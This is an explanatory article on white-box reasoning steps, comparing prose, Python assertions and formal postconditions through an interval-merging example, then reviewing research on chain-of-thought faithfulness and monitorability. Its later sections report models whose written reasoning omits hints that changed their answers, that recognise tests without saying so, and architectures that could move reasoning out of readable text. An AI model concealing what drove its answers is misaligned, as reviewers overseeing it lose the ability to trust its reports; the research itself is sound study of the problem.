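# Natural language, code and formal specifications as media for checkable reasoning steps

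## What is a white-box reasoning step?

A white-box reasoning step is a piece of intermediate work that an AI system writes down, that people can read, that the result depends on, and that someone can check. Such steps matter most when the result is hard to judge directly. AI systems now produce software, database layouts and engineering plans, and a reviewer who sees only the finished design has little basis for judging it. A reviewer who also has the steps can check them too, provided the design really depended on them.

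Every step must be written in some kind of language, called its *medium* here. The medium may be prose in a natural language such as English, program code, or a formal specification. A formal specification states what must hold, but not how to achieve it, in a language with mathematically defined meaning.

### How a language model produces its steps

These systems use large language models. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The systems produce poems, programs and floor plans in text form this way, one token at a time.

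Systems that do design work usually run this process many times. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code wrapped around the model. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and keeps the loop of reasoning, acting and observing running without a person steering each turn. A finished design may therefore come after dozens of rounds, each of which left some text behind.

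Part of that text is the chain of thought, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defined as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". When the prompt included a few examples worked out step by step, the model wrote out steps in its own answers, and the answers improved. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, ahead of a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task.

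Since then developers have built reasoning models, which they train to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The text helps because of how the models are structured. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass each token upward through a fixed stack of layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text already produced. The text therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough run of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before has to pass through it at some point.

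When a result is easy to check, nobody needs to see the reasoning steps behind it. If a model factors a large number, multiplying the factors together shows whether they are right. But *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that most model output has no automatic check, so a person or another model has to judge it. Suppose a model designs a booking database for a clinic that allows one entry per patient per day. A reviewer can see the restriction, but not whether the clinic needs it or the model added it only because many other databases have a similar one. If the intermediate work had included the line "assume that no patient has two appointments on one day", a receptionist could have crossed it out at once. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, uses "process-focused evaluation" for the general case, where confidence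 in an output has to rest on a judgement of the process that produced it.

### From software testing to machine learning

The term "white-box" comes from software testing. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *black box testing* is a method that examines what an application does "without peering into its internal structures or workings", while *White Box Testing* assumes substantial knowledge of those internals. Suppose a program computes postage. A black-box tester enters some parcels and compares the prices with the price list. A white-box tester reads the code, notices a separate rule for parcels above 30 kilograms, and makes sure to test one that weighs 31. However, a tester who works from the code may not notice that a rule is missing.

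Someone who can see inside a postage program can usually understand it, but seeing inside a machine learning model doesn't bring the same understanding. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call for "white-box access", meaning access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the intermediate values in a calculation) and its gradients (how the output changes when the numbers change slightly). An auditor with this access can mount stronger attacks on the model and study it more thoroughly. But the weights are billions of numbers, and having them is far from enough to know why the model gave a particular answer.

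In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) tried to define what people want when they ask for a model that is not a black box. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree corresponds to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton also listed algorithmic transparency, which concerns the training procedure and has little bearing on written steps. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's categories, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

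The cap is there because reasoning can be too long for a reader to follow even when every part is plain. Lipton thought that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules might be less transparent than a compact neural network. Likewise, a chain of two thousand clear sentences may be decomposable, in that each sentence makes sense alone, and still be too long for anyone to follow from end to end.

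With white-box reasoning steps, people hope to make a system transparent through the text that passes between the network's rounds of work. The network itself stays as opaque as before. Carlsmith compares this arrangement to a company whose employees have unreadable brains but write memos. The company is transparent to the extent that the memos reflect what actually drives it.

### Readable, load-bearing, checkable

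That last proviso is why reading cannot be the whole test. The three conditions come apart, and in more than one direction.

A reasoning step can be readable without having produced the result. Bongard problems are visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates one set of pictures from another. A model may state the rule "spirals on one side, non-spirals on the other" and sort the pictures correctly, but *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) warns that the sorting may depend on a spurious cue in the images. The paper's remedy is to write the rule as a program and use that program to sort the pictures, so that the stated rule determines the result. Lipton saw a similar gap in what he called post-hoc interpretations, which explain a prediction but may not show how the model arrived at it.

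A reasoning step is *load-bearing* if the result depends on it, so that changing the step changes the result. Korbak and colleagues mention experiments that test for this by altering a chain of thought and checking whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the answer probably did not depend much on the text. A related term, *faithfulness*, means the degree to which a written explanation reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers already know that chains of thought are often not fully faithful.

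In the reverse case, the model relies on a step that nobody can read. The argument from working memory shows that, for hard enough tasks, the text must contain information the model uses, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model might give ordinary tokens quite different meanings, which no reader could decode. In 2025 they thought that current models did not do this, because training on human writing gives a model a strong tendency to use words as people do, but they said further training could wear this tendency away.

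A step can also be checkable without the model's answer depending on it. Suppose a model is choosing a beam for a storage room and writes that twelve hooks carrying 40 kilograms each will hold 480 kilograms in total. Anyone can confirm that calculation, but if the model then chooses the beam based on similar rooms in its training data, the calculation had no effect on the choice.

A step can be hard to check even when it is readable and the result depends on it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a program that merges overlapping intervals, turning 1–3, 2–5 and 8–9 into 1–5 and 8–9. The usual method goes through the list once and compares each interval only with the latest merged one, so it works only if the list is sorted. Any programmer can follow the step "The list should be sorted before merging", and the result depends on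 it. A person can look for the line of code that sorts the list, but a machine can't evaluate the English sentence as written against the actual list while the program runs.

### Four properties of a medium

How far a step can meet the three conditions depends partly on the medium, and four properties are the most useful for comparing media. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) provides scales for two of them, ambiguity and expressiveness. It covers restricted forms of English that lie somewhere between ordinary English and logic.

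A statement is *ambiguous* if it has more than one reading. "Sorted" in the sentence about intervals is ambiguous because it may mean sorted by starting point or by end point. If the intervals 2–3 and 1–5 are sorted by end point, the usual merging method returns 2–5 and loses the stretch from 1 to 2. "The merging should be fast" is vague rather than ambiguous, since it has one reading with unclear limits. Kuhn puts English at the bottom of his scale of precision, because virtually every sentence is vague to some degree and most sentences of any complexity are ambiguous without their context. The languages at the top give each text exactly one meaning, which a machine can derive. Kuhn sets aside how symbols connect to things in the world, which is a problem for every language. A formula can be exact about a quantity named `load` even if nobody has measured the load on the real beam.

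*Expressiveness* is the range of things that people can say in a medium. The English sentence "Choose the layout that a nervous patient will find least confusing" has no counterpart in propositional logic, which combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". Kuhn rates English highest, because it can express anything that one person can communicate to another, and propositional logic lowest. Other formal languages fall between them. First-order logic, which adds "for every" and relations between things, is in the middle class. The order is only partial, because two languages may each express something that the other cannot. Kuhn meant the scheme to describe languages, not to rank them.

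*Executability* means that a machine can run the step and produce its result. For example, Python can run the line `intervals.sort()` to put the list in order, whereas a person or a model has to act on the sentence "put the intervals in order" to get the same result.

*Verifiability* is the property that a definite procedure can decide whether a step is right by a stated standard. The multiplication 12 × 40 = 480 is verifiable. So is an *assertion*, a true-or-false condition that a programmer places in a program and the machine evaluates when the program runs. In the interval example, the assertion might require that no interval start earlier than the one before it, and the machine would test this on the actual list at that point in the run. Asking a second language model for its opinion of the English version is not a definite procedure. A step can also be executable without being verifiable,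 because a program can run to the end without trouble and still return the wrong answer, and the error can't be detected without a standard to check the answer against.

### Code, specification and proof

The standard often comes from a specification, which defines what a result must be like, whereas code defines how to get it. Code for sorting might repeatedly take the smallest remaining item and add it to the end of the output until none remain. The specification might require that the output be in increasing order and contain exactly the items of the input. Dozens of different sorting programs meet this specification. Engineers made this distinction long before language models. IEEE (1998) recommended that a software requirements specification define what the software must do and not describe any design or implementation details. A *formal* specification is also written in a language with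 a mathematical meaning that a machine can work with.

A *proof* explains why the code meets the specification. In the sorting example, every item already in the output is no larger than any item still to be added, so adding the next one cannot break the order. The code stops only when no items remain to be added, so none are left out. This argument holds for every possible list, whereas an assertion checks only the list in the current run. In formal work, a program called a verifier or a proof assistant checks each inference in such an argument.

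The scope of a proof depends on its inputs. In the workflow of *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model translates an ordinary program into the language of a verifier. Users get separate formal texts for the program, the property to be proved and the assumptions about the environment, such as how the libraries that the program calls behave. They can inspect all of these texts, and the proof shows that the translated program has the property if the assumptions hold. It does not show that the translation behaves like the original program or that the assumptions are true, so the paper uses the weaker name "formal program reasoning".

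The specification itself can also be wrong. Engineers separate *verification*, checking that a design meets its specification, from *validation*, checking that the specification is what people want. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* quotes how the software engineer Barry Boehm put the difference in 1984: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The distinction also applies outside software. In NASA's account of systems engineering, verification shows that an end product conforms to its requirements, whether engineers built, coded or bought it.

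Amster and colleagues use the sorting example to show how a design can pass one check and fail the other. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, and someone writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no elements out of order, so the program meets the specification and a verifier will accept the proof. The verifier compares the code with the specification, not with what the person wanted, which was a sorted version of the input. Their benchmark includes 182 defective pairs of an English requirement and a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The code passes verification in every pair, but the source material required this by design, so the figure does not measure how often people or models make such mistakes. It does confirm that the verifier will not catch them, and that someone has to compare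 the specification with what was wanted.

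## What does the same design step look like in prose, code and a formal specification?

Merging overlapping intervals is a task small enough to write out in full in all three media. An interval such as `[1, 3]` covers every number from 1 to 3, including both ends. The aim is to produce a list that covers the same numbers as the input, with no two intervals overlapping. The usual method is to sort the list and go through it once.

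### The sentence

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* gives the first half of this method in prose as "The intervals should be sorted before merging." "Sorted" could mean by start point or by end point, and both are common. AlgoMaster, a tutorial site, recommends sorting by start for merging and by end for selection problems, where the aim is usually to fit in as many non-overlapping intervals as possible.

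The word "merging" doesn't quite settle whether to sort by start point or end point. A program can also merge a list sorted by end point if it works backwards from the last interval and keeps track of the smallest start. The sentence is good advice on either reading, and the right reading depends on the merging loop, which nobody has written yet.

### The program

A programmer has to choose one of the two orders, because the sorting command needs to know what to compare. The example program in the paper has the wrong one for its loop. With shorter names, it looks like this:

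```python
def merge(intervals):
    intervals.sort(key=lambda p: p[1])       # p[0] is the start, p[1] the end
    out = []
    for start, end in intervals:
        if not out or out[-1][1] < start:
            out.append([start, end])         # gap: begin a new interval
        else:
            out[-1][1] = max(out[-1][1], end)   # no gap: stretch the last one
    return out
```

Here `out[-1]` is the latest merged interval and `out[-1][1]` is its end. For the input `[[10, 20], [1, 100]]`, sorting by end point does not change the order, since 20 is less than 100. The list `out` is empty at first, so the first pass through the loop puts `[10, 20]` into it. On the second pass, `start` is 1 and `end` is 100. The condition 20 < 1 is false, so the program takes the `else` branch and raises the end from 20 to 100. It returns `[[10, 100]]`.

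The right answer is `[[1, 100]]`, because the interval from 10 to 20 lies inside the one from 1 to 100. The program's output is missing the stretch from 1 up to 10. The loop can move the end of a merged interval but never its start, so it works only if no later interval starts earlier. If the program had sorted by start point, `[1, 100]` would have come first and the same loop would have given the right result.

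The faulty program doesn't crash, and it returns a list of the right type. It gives the right answer most of the time, because it can fail only when some interval lies inside another that starts earlier. In every other case, sorting by end point also puts the start points in order. The task is a common programming exercise, and JuliaLang's *56. Merge Intervals* and NeetCode's page of the same name each give two worked examples. The program gets all four right, so a reviewer who tried only those would have missed the fault.

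### An assertion between sorting and merging

The paper's remedy is to place the assertion about start points just after the sort. An equivalent line is:

```python
assert all(a[0] <= b[0] for a, b in zip(intervals, intervals[1:]))
```

On the example input, the first comparison is 10 <= 1, which is false, so the program stops before merging begins. The programmer gets an error next to the faulty sort, rather than having to trace a strange final answer back to it. The assertion in effect picks one reading of the prose step, in which "in order" means in order of start point.

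The assertion checks only the current run, so it misses the fault whenever the faulty sort happens to leave the start points in order, as it does with 1–3, 2–5 and 8–9. The paper's example of a badly chosen assertion, `len(intervals) >= 0`, catches nothing because it is true of every list. Asserting *before* merging that the intervals don't overlap would stop a correct program on inputs that need merging. Both mistakes were common in the model-written assertions that the paper measured.

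### Two postconditions

The assertion applies to only one method, so a correct program that sorted by end point and merged backwards would fail it. A formal specification of the whole task avoids this problem by omitting the method, including the step described in prose. It consists of a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards.

The precondition is that no input interval ends before it starts. Both versions of the exercise list it as a constraint. Without it, the input could contain `[5, 3]`, which covers no numbers.

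For the postcondition, let `s[i]` and `e[i]` be the start and end of the output's interval number `i`. A first attempt might be:

```
for every i:                    s[i] <= e[i]
for every i except the last:    e[i] < s[i+1]
```

This is a fair rendering of "in order, with no overlaps", but it's far too weak because neither line refers to the input. The output can omit any part of the input and still pass. The wrong answer `[[10, 100]]` passes, since a single interval has no neighbour to overlap, and so does an empty list, as in the sorting example.

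A stronger postcondition keeps both lines and adds a third:

```
for every number x:    output covers x  if and only if  input covers x
```

A list covers `x` if one of its intervals has `s <= x <= e`. The input covers 5, because `[1, 100]` does, but `[[10, 100]]` doesn't, so that wrong answer fails. The empty list also fails at 5, and `[[1, 100]]` passes.

Both directions of "if and only if" matter. The exercise text on both sites asks for intervals that "cover all the intervals in the input", and `[[0, 1000]]` literally does that too. No sensible reader would interpret the text that way, but a formula that required only this coverage would allow it.

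Even "every number" needs a decision. If `x` ranges over whole numbers, `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` and `[[1, 4]]` cover the same ones, and both pass as the answer to the input `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`. Yet NeetCode uses exactly that pair as its example of intervals that don't overlap. If `x` ranges over all real numbers, 2.5 tells the two lists apart and only the first passes. The price is that no machine can try every real number, so the line can't run as written. (A programmer can get round this here. Coverage changes only at end points, so it's enough to test those and one number between each neighbouring pair.)

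It is easy to make such a condition too weak or too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which examined specifications written by language models, warns that weak postconditions could let incorrect code pass formal verification. It also describes an interval task on which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a postcondition so strict that correct solutions failed it.

### The sentence returns inside a proof

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of the same task in Lean, a proof assistant. This version comes from a benchmark of verified software described in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026). Its intervals have whole-number endpoints and are half-open, so `[1, 3)` contains 1 and 2 but not 3.

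The strong postcondition appears as two theorems, one about order and gaps and one about coverage. A further lemma shows that two ordered lists of intervals with gaps between them are identical if they cover the same points, so each input has only one correct output. This works with whole numbers because the intervals are half-open. The number at the end of each interval is always uncovered, so every gap shows up in the coverage.

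The program in this version sorts the intervals by start point and then merges them. Yao and colleagues used a system of language-model agents to prove that the merged list covers the same points as the original. The first attempt unfolded the merging code case by case and got stuck. An agent reviewing the attempt noted that the cases did not include the fact that the list was sorted. The system then added this as a premise, proposing the lemma that merging preserves coverage if no interval starts later than any that follow it.

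That premise restates the prose step but specifies which end the intervals are sorted by. The proof of coverage uses this premise. The same proof would fail for the faulty Python program, because the premise is false for `[[10, 20], [1, 100]]` after a sort by end point.

This precision makes the proof file long. The finished version takes 2,471 lines to cover 56 statements about merging and two related operations. A reviewer can let Lean check the proofs but still has to read the statements.

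### Intervals that touch

The prose step doesn't specify whether `[1, 2]` and `[2, 3]` should become `[1, 3]`, and the word "overlapping" in the task's name gives very little guidance. The Python program merges them. When it reaches the second interval, the condition 2 < 2 is false, so it extends the first one. With `<=` in place of `<`, it would have kept them separate. The programmer may have typed `<` without noticing that it settled this question.

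There is no standard rule for whether ranges that only touch count as overlapping. In JuliaLang's copy of the exercise, `[1, 4]` and `[4, 5]` overlap, and NeetCode's copy has the same rule. But *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024), which groups the address ranges of machine instructions, treats ranges that only touch as separate and notes that its definition differs from others. This suits its purpose, because instructions often sit end to end in memory and the other rule would group them together.

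The Python library described in PyPI's *intervaltree* has a setting called `strict` that lets the user choose whether to merge intervals that only touch. According to Tessl's *bulk operations*, which reproduces documentation for the merging function, these intervals stay separate when `strict` is on and merge when it's off. According to the library's own notes for version 3, the default used to differ between methods.

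In the postcondition, the line `e[i] < s[i+1]` rules out `[[1, 2], [2, 3]]` as an output, so touching intervals must merge. Changing `<` to `<=` would allow both that output and `[[1, 3]]`, along with any other way of cutting `[1, 3]` into touching pieces, because all of these lists cover the same numbers. To require that touching intervals stay separate, the specification would also need a condition on the boundaries of the input intervals.

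The Lean version has a function that tests whether two intervals overlap, and by that test `[1, 2)` and `[2, 3)` don't. But `mergeOverlaps` merges them, as the theorem about gaps requires. This isn't necessarily a mistake, and both definitions are exact, but anyone who relied on the name `mergeOverlaps` would expect the two intervals to stay separate.

### Who booked the room?

Suppose the intervals are room bookings. The database system PostgreSQL has a data type for intervals, and the examples in its *8.17. Range Types* store meeting-room reservations as half-open ranges. A booking from 9 to 10 then doesn't clash with one from 10 to 11, because the first range excludes 10.

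If Ana has the room from 9 to 10 and Ben has it from 10 to 11, merging gives a single interval from 9 to 11. That's the right answer for a caretaker who wants to know when to heat the room, but it doesn't show whose meeting is on at half past ten. The result still satisfies the strong postcondition because the merged list covers the same hours. The task defined an interval as just a pair of numbers, so an interval couldn't include a name.

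Existing software can record whose booking an interval represents. In *intervaltree.py*, Debian's copy of the Python library's source code, an interval can carry data besides its two ends, and the code treats two intervals with the same ends but different data as different. The merging function in Tessl's documentation can take a rule for combining the data. A function in the Pipeline package merges adjoining intervals only if they hold the same value, which would keep Ana's booking separate from Ben's.

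Someone could also write that last rule as a formal condition: for every time and every person, the output has that person in the room at that time if and only if the input does. The difficulty is knowing that the task requires this condition, because that depends on what the merged list is for, and none of the versions below records its purpose.

| Version | What it fixed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
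| Prose step | Sorting comes before merging | Which end to sort by; whether touching intervals merge |
| Python program | Sort by end point; touching intervals merge | Whether either choice was intended |
| Assertion | Start points in order, on this run | Whether the merging that follows is right |
| Weak postcondition | Output in order, with gaps | Any connection with the input |
| Strong postcondition, over real numbers | One right output for each input | The method; who booked |

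## Does a written chain of thought show how a model reached its answer?

A model's answer may depend heavily on the chain of thought written before it or not at all, so reading the chain of thought may not show how the model reached the answer. In a Python program, by contrast, the line that sorts a list is the operation itself, so anyone who reads it knows what happened to the list. Most of the evidence on how chains of thought relate to answers comes from experiments that alter the question or the text.

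### How the text can misreport the computation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues argue at length that a written chain of thought does not show how a model reached its answer. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose everything that influenced the answer. The last requirement is hard to meet, and much of the later dispute is about it.

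One of their examples is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model may wrongly write that the third side is 16, then use the correct length of 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning a correction. Following the written steps would give 33 instead of 30, so the model must have found the 13 in some way that it didn't write down.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying. This is weaker evidence than the triangle example, because the model gave its description afterwards, on request, rather than while working out the answer.

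Barez and colleagues argue that such mismatches arise because a transformer can work toward an answer in several ways at once, while its written reasoning presents steps one at a time. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall the fact, run a procedure and match the problem to similar ones in its training data. A written explanation will probably describe only one of these methods.

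### The hint experiment

In the best-known test, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

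*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the idea to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that paper's main figures and repeats the design on 12 open-weight models. Young first recorded each model's answers to 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint. For each question, Young then chose a wrong option at random and asked again with a hint that pointed to it, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hint counted as an influence only if the model switched to the hinted option. Young checked only those cases to see whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share in which it did.

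Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rates are higher. A language model serving as judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Model | Hint acknowledged, single judge | Hint acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
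|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 therefore has three rates: 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. Young attributes the gap between the first two to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Quoting any one of these rates as the faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1 would be a mistake.

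The phrase search accepted any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. For the professor hint, the phrase search gave 97.3% and the judge gave 53.9%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases the judge did not find that the written reasoning relied on the professor's view. A reader of such a chain could easily think that the model had considered the opinion and set it aside.

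Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. The judge found an acknowledgement in 79.4% of cases where the hint was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% of cases where the model was told it had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation. The lower rate is a concern for design work, where earlier drafts and other people's stated preferences are much more common than stolen answer keys.

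Training a model to reason at length seems to make it more likely to mention cues that changed its answer, though not for every kind of cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59.4% of the answers that the cue had changed, compared with 6.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model. For another kind of cue, the rate was zero for both models.

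The text a reviewer sees also matters. Reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both texts for keywords and found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A keyword count is crude, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A reviewer who reads only the answer therefore has a much poorer record than one who reads the working text.

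### Cutting the chain short and adding mistakes

The hint experiment looks for influences that are missing from the text. It doesn't test whether the sentences in the text affected the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by changing the text and asking the model for its answer again. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the chains were short, averaging four sentences.

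The first test cut each chain of thought off after every sentence, and also before the first, and had the model answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with none of the chain as with all of it, the answer was probably fixed before the chain was written. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

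The second test replaced one sentence of the chain with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of all Huhulians who own at least four. The original chain multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, which is correct. When the chain was changed to say 20% instead of 24%, the model got 6%, which wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model clearly used the altered line, even though the question still contained the right figure. Results by task were much the same as in the first test.

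A model has little need to rely on its written chain of thought when a question is easy. The model tested scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without a chain, while on AQuA the chain raised its score from 28% to 43%. But a chain can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only set where the answers depended on the chain more.

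Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains with rows of dots, to test whether the extra room for computation explained the benefit. The dots did not improve accuracy. Rewording the chains made little difference to performance either, so the benefit appears to come from what the sentences mean.

If editing the chain of thought changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model used the text. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144. Barez and colleagues take this kind of result as a sign that the model wasn't relying on the line. But it only shows that the model could reach the answer without the line. A network with several routes to the answer might have used the line the first time and another route the second.

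### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

Korbak and colleagues make the main counterargument, that a transformer has to use the written text as working memory for long reasoning because results from its upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the written tokens.

Suppose a network has 100 layers and a problem takes 1,000 operations, each needing one layer and the result of the previous operation. A wider network wouldn't help, because the operations can't run in parallel. One pass completes at most 100 operations, so the model needs at least ten passes. It therefore has to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next through the written tokens at least nine times.

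Information can also pass between tokens without appearing in the text, because the upper layers at a new token can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. A system that runs each step in a separate call to the model and passes on only text removes this link. The argument shows that long reasoning must leave something in the text, but the text may still omit relevant parts of it.

The argument also holds only for tasks that need more steps in sequence than one pass can supply. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of writing reasoning down, which applies to such tasks, from a *propensity* to do so, which a model may show on any task and may lose with further training. Copying an option from a hint takes very little sequential work, so the argument gives no reason to expect that a model will mention the hint, and the hint experiments don't refute it.

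The same limit applies to design. A model probably needs to write out a long load calculation to complete it, but it may not need written steps when it chooses a database layout because the layout resembles many others in its training data. That kind of choice is often the one a reviewer most wants explained.

The text must also be in language that people can understand, and models may write text whose meaning readers miss.

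The last condition is that information can't flow back down inside the network, and some newer designs don't meet it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, describes the "looped" transformer, which feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before the model writes anything. If the network in the example ran 50 of its 100 layers ten times, one pass would contain 550 sequential layers of work. The 1,000 operations would then need two passes instead of ten, and the text would have to carry intermediate results once instead of nine times.

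According to Kahn, OpenAI uses this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers there replied that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning stays legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. Several safety experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

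### Is leaving something out the same as misreporting?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that critics have read too much into the hint experiment, which tests whether a chain of thought mentions one influence that the experimenters planted. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a network, so every chain leaves things out. In their view, a chain that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

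The first experiment reproduced the usual result on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked an option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

They then tested in other ways whether the text of those chains mattered. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. So a fair number of chains that omitted the hint still affected the answer, though in most settings the majority did not. In another test, they trained a model to forget the content of a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step for which it did. But the model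 answers without any chain in this test, so a changed answer shows that the model relied on the knowledge the step expresses, not necessarily that it used the written step.

Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint and *k* = 16, the probability was close to 0.9 for one model, gemma-3-4b, and below 0.5 for the other two. With the other two hints, it hardly rose as *k* increased. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor hint is incompleteness.

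This measure is generous. If each chain has an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A reviewer who reads one chain would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would make the curves rise in a similar way for every hint, but this doesn't hold when the starting rates are very different. With a 0.1% chance per chain, the probability for 16 chains is only 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph.

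Their third experiment is the most convincing. For each question they had an old chain, which the model wrote without the hint, and a new chain, which it wrote with the hint but which didn't mention it. They swapped these around and measured *p*, the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over the questions:

```
direct effect   =  p(hint, old chain)     -  p(no hint, old chain)
indirect effect =  p(no hint, new chain)  -  p(no hint, old chain)
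```

The indirect effect measures only the text's influence on the answer, because neither term includes the hint itself. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for every combination of small model and question set, so the hint had changed the reasoning, which had then changed the answer. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the models took the answer from the hint and the text contributed less.

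The experimenters used a model to identify the chains that omit the hint, but it did so unreliably, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, their findings held when they repeated the dots test and the forgetting test on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

The third result isn't very reassuring for a reviewer. Suppose a client mentions that the director likes steel, and the model's chain of thought gives maintenance costs as the reason for choosing a steel frame. Every sentence may be true, and the argument may have produced the choice, but nobody reading it would know to ask whether the director's preference led the model to reject timber. Such a chain can fairly be called incomplete, but it would still mislead the reviewer.

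The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because part of the dispute is over what "faithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues call a chain "causal" if its steps affect the answer, and accept that a causal chain may not disclose everything. They count such an omission as a failure of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava don't.

### Reasoning that stays inside the model

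The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a more direct view of what chains leave out. It estimates which words an internal state of the model makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text, using averages over a thousand prompts. It produces a ranked list of words for each layer and token.

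In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and "introspect deeply". It only counted to five, but the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In other cases, the lens detected a bug in code the model was reading, or signs that the model had recognized a situation as a test when the output didn't mention it.

According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked these internal representations, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. So a model can reason with concepts that it could put into words but doesn't write down. The lens doesn't give a full record of this unwritten reasoning either, since it is approximate and in its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

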